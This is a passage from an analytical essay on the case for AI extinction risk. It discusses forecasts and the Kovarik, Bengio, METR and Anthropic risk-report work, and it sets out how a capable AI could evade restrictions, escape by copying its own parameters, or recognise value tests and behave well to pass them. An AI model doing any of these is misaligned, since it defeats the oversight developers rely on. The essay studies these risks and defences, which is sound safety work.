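| Its goal is not one we would choose | 98% | 70% | 20% |
| That goal is best served without us | 98% | 60% | 50% |
| It succeeds | 98% | 70% | 50% |
| All four | 92% | 26% | 4.5% |

A forecaster has to be nearly certain of every premise to reach a figure like MIRI's. The doubtful forecaster thinks training will probably produce an acceptable goal, but still ends up with almost the same probability that the engineer gave for her bridge. Someone can therefore be too sceptical to share the book's confidence and still accept its warning.

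An assurance is different because it can rest on a single premise being very unlikely. To bring her total down to one in 10,000 just by learning more about how training shapes goals, the uncertain forecaster would have to lower her estimate of the chance of an unwanted goal from 70 per cent to about one in 3,800.

The claim in the book's title is conditional on someone building the system, so it does not need the first premise. Without that premise, the uncertain forecaster's figure rises to 29 per cent. The product also depends on how finely we divide the argument. Someone who splits "it succeeds" into five steps and cautiously gives each one 80 per cent will get 33 per cent for the whole, perhaps without noticing that she would have said 70 if asked directly. The total also excludes other routes to catastrophe, which people could cause by misusing a system that does exactly what they tell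 it.

### Unknowable yet knowable

Critics of the book object that it treats the future as both unknowable and knowable. They have some grounds for this, because MIRI writes that developers have "little ability to predict the behavior of novel systems" yet is more than 90 per cent sure of the outcome.

MIRI does not contradict itself by being sure of the ending and unsure of the behaviour that leads there, because these are predictions of different things. We can likewise be sure that a strong chess program will win without knowing its moves.

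Conitzer's argument in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* can strengthen the objection, though he is not reviewing the book. He expects a superintelligence to have options that our concepts hardly fit. Since nobody can give an example of an option people can't conceive of, he tells stories in which humans serve ants. In one, the humans find it satisfying to kill anteaters near ant colonies. They build enormous anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies and spear them, usually before they have eaten many ants. An ant that knew what satisfied the humans could have correctly predicted that many anteaters would die. But it had no concept of a farm, so it would probably have concluded that the colonies would be safer.

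Conitzer complains that much writing about AI risk describes disasters we could easily have foreseen, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. If he is right, we might be unable to understand the actual disaster even afterwards.

We can still state the book's forecast, because whether people are alive is a question we understand. An ant can likewise notice dead ants without understanding what killed them. Supporting the forecast is harder. To show that most goals are best served without us, we have to compare the outcomes available to the system, and Conitzer argues that we can't list them. Unfamiliar options needn't be bad for us, either. In another of his stories, humans fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to keeping the ants of Earth safe.

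The reply from chess also leaves out where the goal comes from. We know Stockfish's goal from the rules of chess. For a future AI system, let g be the probability that its goal is best served without us and s the probability that it achieves its goal. Once someone has built the system, the chance of catastrophe is g × s. Suppose we learn that the system is much more capable than we thought, so that s rises from 50 to 99 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then rises from 45 to 89 per cent for someone who puts g at 90 per cent, but only from 5 to 9.9 per cent for someone who puts g at 10 per cent. However large s becomes, the chance of catastrophe can't exceed g. Someone who was sure that the system shared our goals could use the same confidence in its abilities to forecast a golden age.

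So the reply shows that the book is consistent, but not that it is right. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that they don't need to know the goal, because nearly all the candidates lead to the same place. That would be enough if true, but it depends on which goals training favours, which we can't determine by counting the possible goals, and on how much a system would give up to gain resources, which the theorems about power-seeking don't establish. The argument must also show that a system that took control would leave no survivors. If sparing people reduced what a system could achieve by a millionth, a goal that gave our survival slightly more weight than that would be enough to save us. Training might well fail to produce even that much concern, but confidence that the system would win is not evidence that training would fail in this way.

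### Models too simple to test the argument

One might hope to settle the matter with a mathematical model or a small experiment. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, explain why this may be very hard. They examine the claim that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. Their representative argument for it runs roughly as follows:

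1. Any attempt to specify what we value will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happy" or "alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An agent with an imperfectly specified goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. The agent might also kill people to stop them from objecting.
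4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent, because the world offers many ways round them.

Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a model must contain before it can test this argument. They compare it to a dispute about whether a rocket aimed straight at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model of the flight can be inaccurate in many ways and still be useful, but a model in which the Moon stands still can't address the point. For the argument about extinction, familiar models fail in similar ways:

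| Model | Why it can't test the argument |
|---|---|
| An agent with two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" | The labels remove the difficulty of specifying what harm is |
| Gather Town, a virtual venue for conferences | Nobody can take most of its parts to pieces |
| Coast Runners, a boat-racing game | A boat can crash, but no outcome represents the extinction of humanity |
| A perfect simulation of the real world | Nobody could work out an agent's best strategies in it and prove that they were the best |

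The simulation meets the conditions derived from the argument but is too complicated to analyse. Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be beyond rigorous analysis. The obvious alternative, experimenting with increasingly powerful AI, is dangerous if the claim is true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that human extinction caused by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

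This is not evidence for or against the book. If a model would give a reassuring answer whether or not the danger was real, that answer is not evidence about the danger, and the same is true of an alarming answer. This also isn't a proof, since nobody has shown that a simple model meeting all the conditions is impossible.

Kovarik and colleagues accept that researchers might learn more by studying parts of the question separately. Researchers can learn something about unintended goals from the video-game agents that ran past the coin, although nothing in the game stands for extinction. The four-state example of an agent choosing between left and right has no people in it, but it still helps explain why an agent might keep its options open. Researchers can't use either example to test how the premises work together. An agent might behave well in a game because it cannot change the game's restrictions,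 and a model that treats goals and restrictions separately would leave out this possibility.

The claim that Kovarik and colleagues study is also weaker than a forecast. It covers what would happen at the limit of extreme optimisation, but not whether any real system could get close to that limit. Someone could fully accept it and still give a low probability to the premise that the system succeeds.

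### Approving a successor without predicting it

An assurance about a more capable system can't be a list of its actions, because nobody can write that list. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses that name for the limit on predicting a smarter agent's exact moves. Under this principle, an agent deciding whether to build a better version of itself has to approve the design without knowing what the new version will see, think or do.

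An agent that builds its own successor can reason about all of the successor's actions at once. In the theory of such agents, the successor's actions should appear only inside *quantifiers*, which are expressions such as "for every action". The original agent doesn't need to know which action the successor will take, as long as it can show that every action the successor might take meets some condition.

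Suppose a bank wants to replace a trading program with a better one whose orders its staff can't predict. The account holds £10,000 and must never fall below £1,000. The bank sends every order through a gate that allows only share purchases that are paid for in full and leave at least £1,000 in cash. A share can't be worth less than nothing, so the account stays at £1,000 or more whichever orders pass the gate. The staff can be sure of this without predicting the orders, and a cleverer program would not weaken the proof. But they can't promise a profit without evidence about the program's skill.

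The proof covers every order that goes through the gate, but it does not cover a program that rewrites the gate's software or persuades a clerk to switch it off. Any real restriction is part of the world that the agent can act on. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle round it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could rub out the chalk, build a second robot that nobody has told to stay inside, or promise a person great power in return for carrying out its instructions.

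To close such gaps, the bank would have to prove something about every effect the program could have on the world. That requires a model containing the clerks, the computers and whatever else the program might use, and such a model may be too complicated to analyse. If Conitzer is right about options we can't conceive of, the bank could not even list everything the model has to contain. Such assurances are therefore strongest for systems with few ways to affect anything outside the gate.

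### Assurance from limited abilities

In practice, developers rely on less formal arguments. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

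Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good values. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

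Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review, published in October, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

In terms of the four premises, this assurance depends on the system failing if it tried to cause a catastrophe, and doesn't address what it would try to do. That is a good reason to think a particular model is safe today, but it gets weaker as models improve, whereas a reliable argument about their goals would not.

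An argument about AI safety also needs an upper limit on what a model can do, and completing a task shows only a lower limit. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit from the results. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. METR based that judgement on the general trend in abilities and some information from Anthropic, as well as on the tests.

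METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on Claude Opus 4's limited abilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, but disagreed with the company's argument. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

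Testing a model's values is harder than testing its abilities, because a misaligned model may recognise a test and behave well to pass it. Suppose such a model has a one in five chance of passing each of four tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing them all is one in 625. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that it recognises all four and behaves well throughout, its chance of passing them all is just over 10 per cent, and adding more tests of the same kind will hardly reduce it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

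Even fair tests need many trials to support a strong assurance. If a system behaves well in 300 independent trials, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than 1 per cent of the time in similar conditions. To be equally confident that it misbehaves less than one time in a million, we would need about three million such trials, and we would still learn little about how it behaves in different conditions.

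Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on a company's tests of its values, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to pass them. She also finds companies' statements about safety too vague to verify or disprove. She proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

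### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

An assurance that did not depend on a system being weak would have to concern how training shapes it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose one for a system that answers questions with probabilities and is not meant to pursue goals of its own. Their design has four parts:

1. Software rewrites the training text so that a claim becomes a fact about who made it. "The drug works" becomes "this author wrote that the drug works", and whether the drug works remains a separate question.
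2. The Predictor learns to estimate the probability that an ideal reasoner would give each statement after seeing the same data.
3. Training never takes account of what happens after anyone uses a prediction. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariance*.
4. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the Predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

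Consequence-invariance is meant to remove a reason for a system to steer the world. Suppose a system forecasts a bank run and the forecast starts one. If its developers rewarded forecasts that came true, they would be rewarding it for causing bank runs. Under the proposed design, the Predictor can forecast the effects of its own answer, but those effects never feed back into its training.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would make some serious harm too likely. They consider only harms that would require it to underestimate danger in a coordinated way, usually across many questions. Their main result is

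probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If we group all the Predictors that a random starting point might give by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the formula allows any probability up to 1, so it gives no assurance.

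The formula satisfies Vinge's principle because it covers every Predictor that training might produce without specifying which one it will be. But it follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so safety depends on both numbers being small enough. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but measure neither.

They expect R to be tiny because a dangerous Predictor has to make many errors that fit together. If it had to misjudge ten questions, with an independent 1 per cent chance of each mistake, the probability of making all ten would be one in 10^20. However, a single bias could produce all ten. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the Predictor systematically underrates one kind of danger, there is a 1 per cent chance of all the errors that follow from that bias. In the emergent misalignment experiments, for example, one narrow change led to many bad answers.

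C is expected to be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for being dangerous. This is a counting argument for safety, and Belrose and Pope's parody of counting arguments casts doubt on it. Training on worked sums finds one of the rare functions that can also add new numbers, so training can greatly favour a rare group whose special property nobody rewarded. The comparison isn't exact, because R is a share of randomly initialised Predictors rather than of all possible functions, and simple rules such as addition may be much more common among randomly initialised Predictors. A dangerous pattern with a simple cause could also be much more common among them.

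Consequence-invariance can't provide the assurance by itself. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a fixed set of insecure code examples, with no feedback from later use, and the model still became malicious. This fits the view of Bengio and colleagues that imitating human text can teach a system human motives. They rely on rewriting the training text to prevent this, but they specify only what the rewriting must achieve, without supplying a working method.

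The assurance also covers only one component. It excludes misuse, attacks through cleverly worded questions, agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, and dangers that the training data do not reveal. One of Conitzer's stories suggests that people might build such agents anyway, because letting a system act becomes more tempting the more it knows that we can't understand. In the story, humans are allowed to inform ants but not to act for them. When a fungus strikes, the humans can't save the colonies because ants can't understand infectious disease.

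The proposal is still useful because it identifies two quantities that people could try to estimate. Researchers could train many small Predictors from different starting points, look for shared errors about harm, and check whether these errors become more common during training than they are among untrained Predictors with similar scores. This could not confirm a probability of one in a billion, but it could show quite quickly if the probability was one in a hundred.

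### What preparation needs

Someone who accepts the warning and has no assurance still has to decide what to do and when. MIRI's forecast helps little with timing. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only moderately surprised if it took two decades. A government might use the shorter figure to decide how urgently to act, but a company can't tell from this range whether to finish securing its computers this year or in five years.

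Kraus thinks the book neglects what will happen before a superintelligence exists. It tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its developers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. When the story begins, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when the book came out. Yet its developers do no real safety testing, no meaningful regulation exists, and nobody suspects AI of causing the pandemic. Kraus found this implausible in December 2025. Cotra reports that after a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety, so real events have already differed from the story in at least one respect.

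Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast does not depend on the path the story describes, so an implausible story does not refute the premise that the system would succeed. The story can still help show where to put defences. Kraus mentions stronger security for AI companies and biology laboratories, and cheap language models that continuously check what more powerful ones are writing. If a plan has five steps and defenders have an independent 30 per cent chance of blocking each, the plan works about 17 per cent of the time. If the system can try three separate plans with the same odds, the chance that at least one works is about 42 per cent. Defenders therefore gain most by guarding a step that many plans share. For example, an AI that wants to escape its developers' control will often need a copy of its own parameters somewhere else, and the developers can guard the parameters without knowing what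 the AI would do next.

Early signs can partly replace a forecast of timing, if people can recognise them. Anthropic has set a threshold that is meant to give early warning that its models could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A threshold is much less useful as a warning when informed people can't agree whether it has been crossed. The warning must also come early enough for people to respond. If better security takes a year to build and dangerous abilities appear six months after the warning, the security will be six months late. Cotra thinks it is hard to put confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve AI might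 suddenly speed up progress.

How much we can learn about later AI systems from today's depends on how abruptly the systems change. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every AI we can safely test is by definition too weak to kill everyone, so methods that work on it may fail on the first one strong enough to do so. They compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus replies that they do not explain why the change should be so sudden. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use one to help test the next and correct mistakes as they go. Anthropic lists the possibility of a sudden change in its models' abilities or behaviour as a limitation of its own argument. A company that wants to rely on gradual progress could write down the abilities and behaviour it expects from each new model before training it. If these predictions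 were repeatedly far off, the company would have a reason to stop relying on tests of the previous generation.
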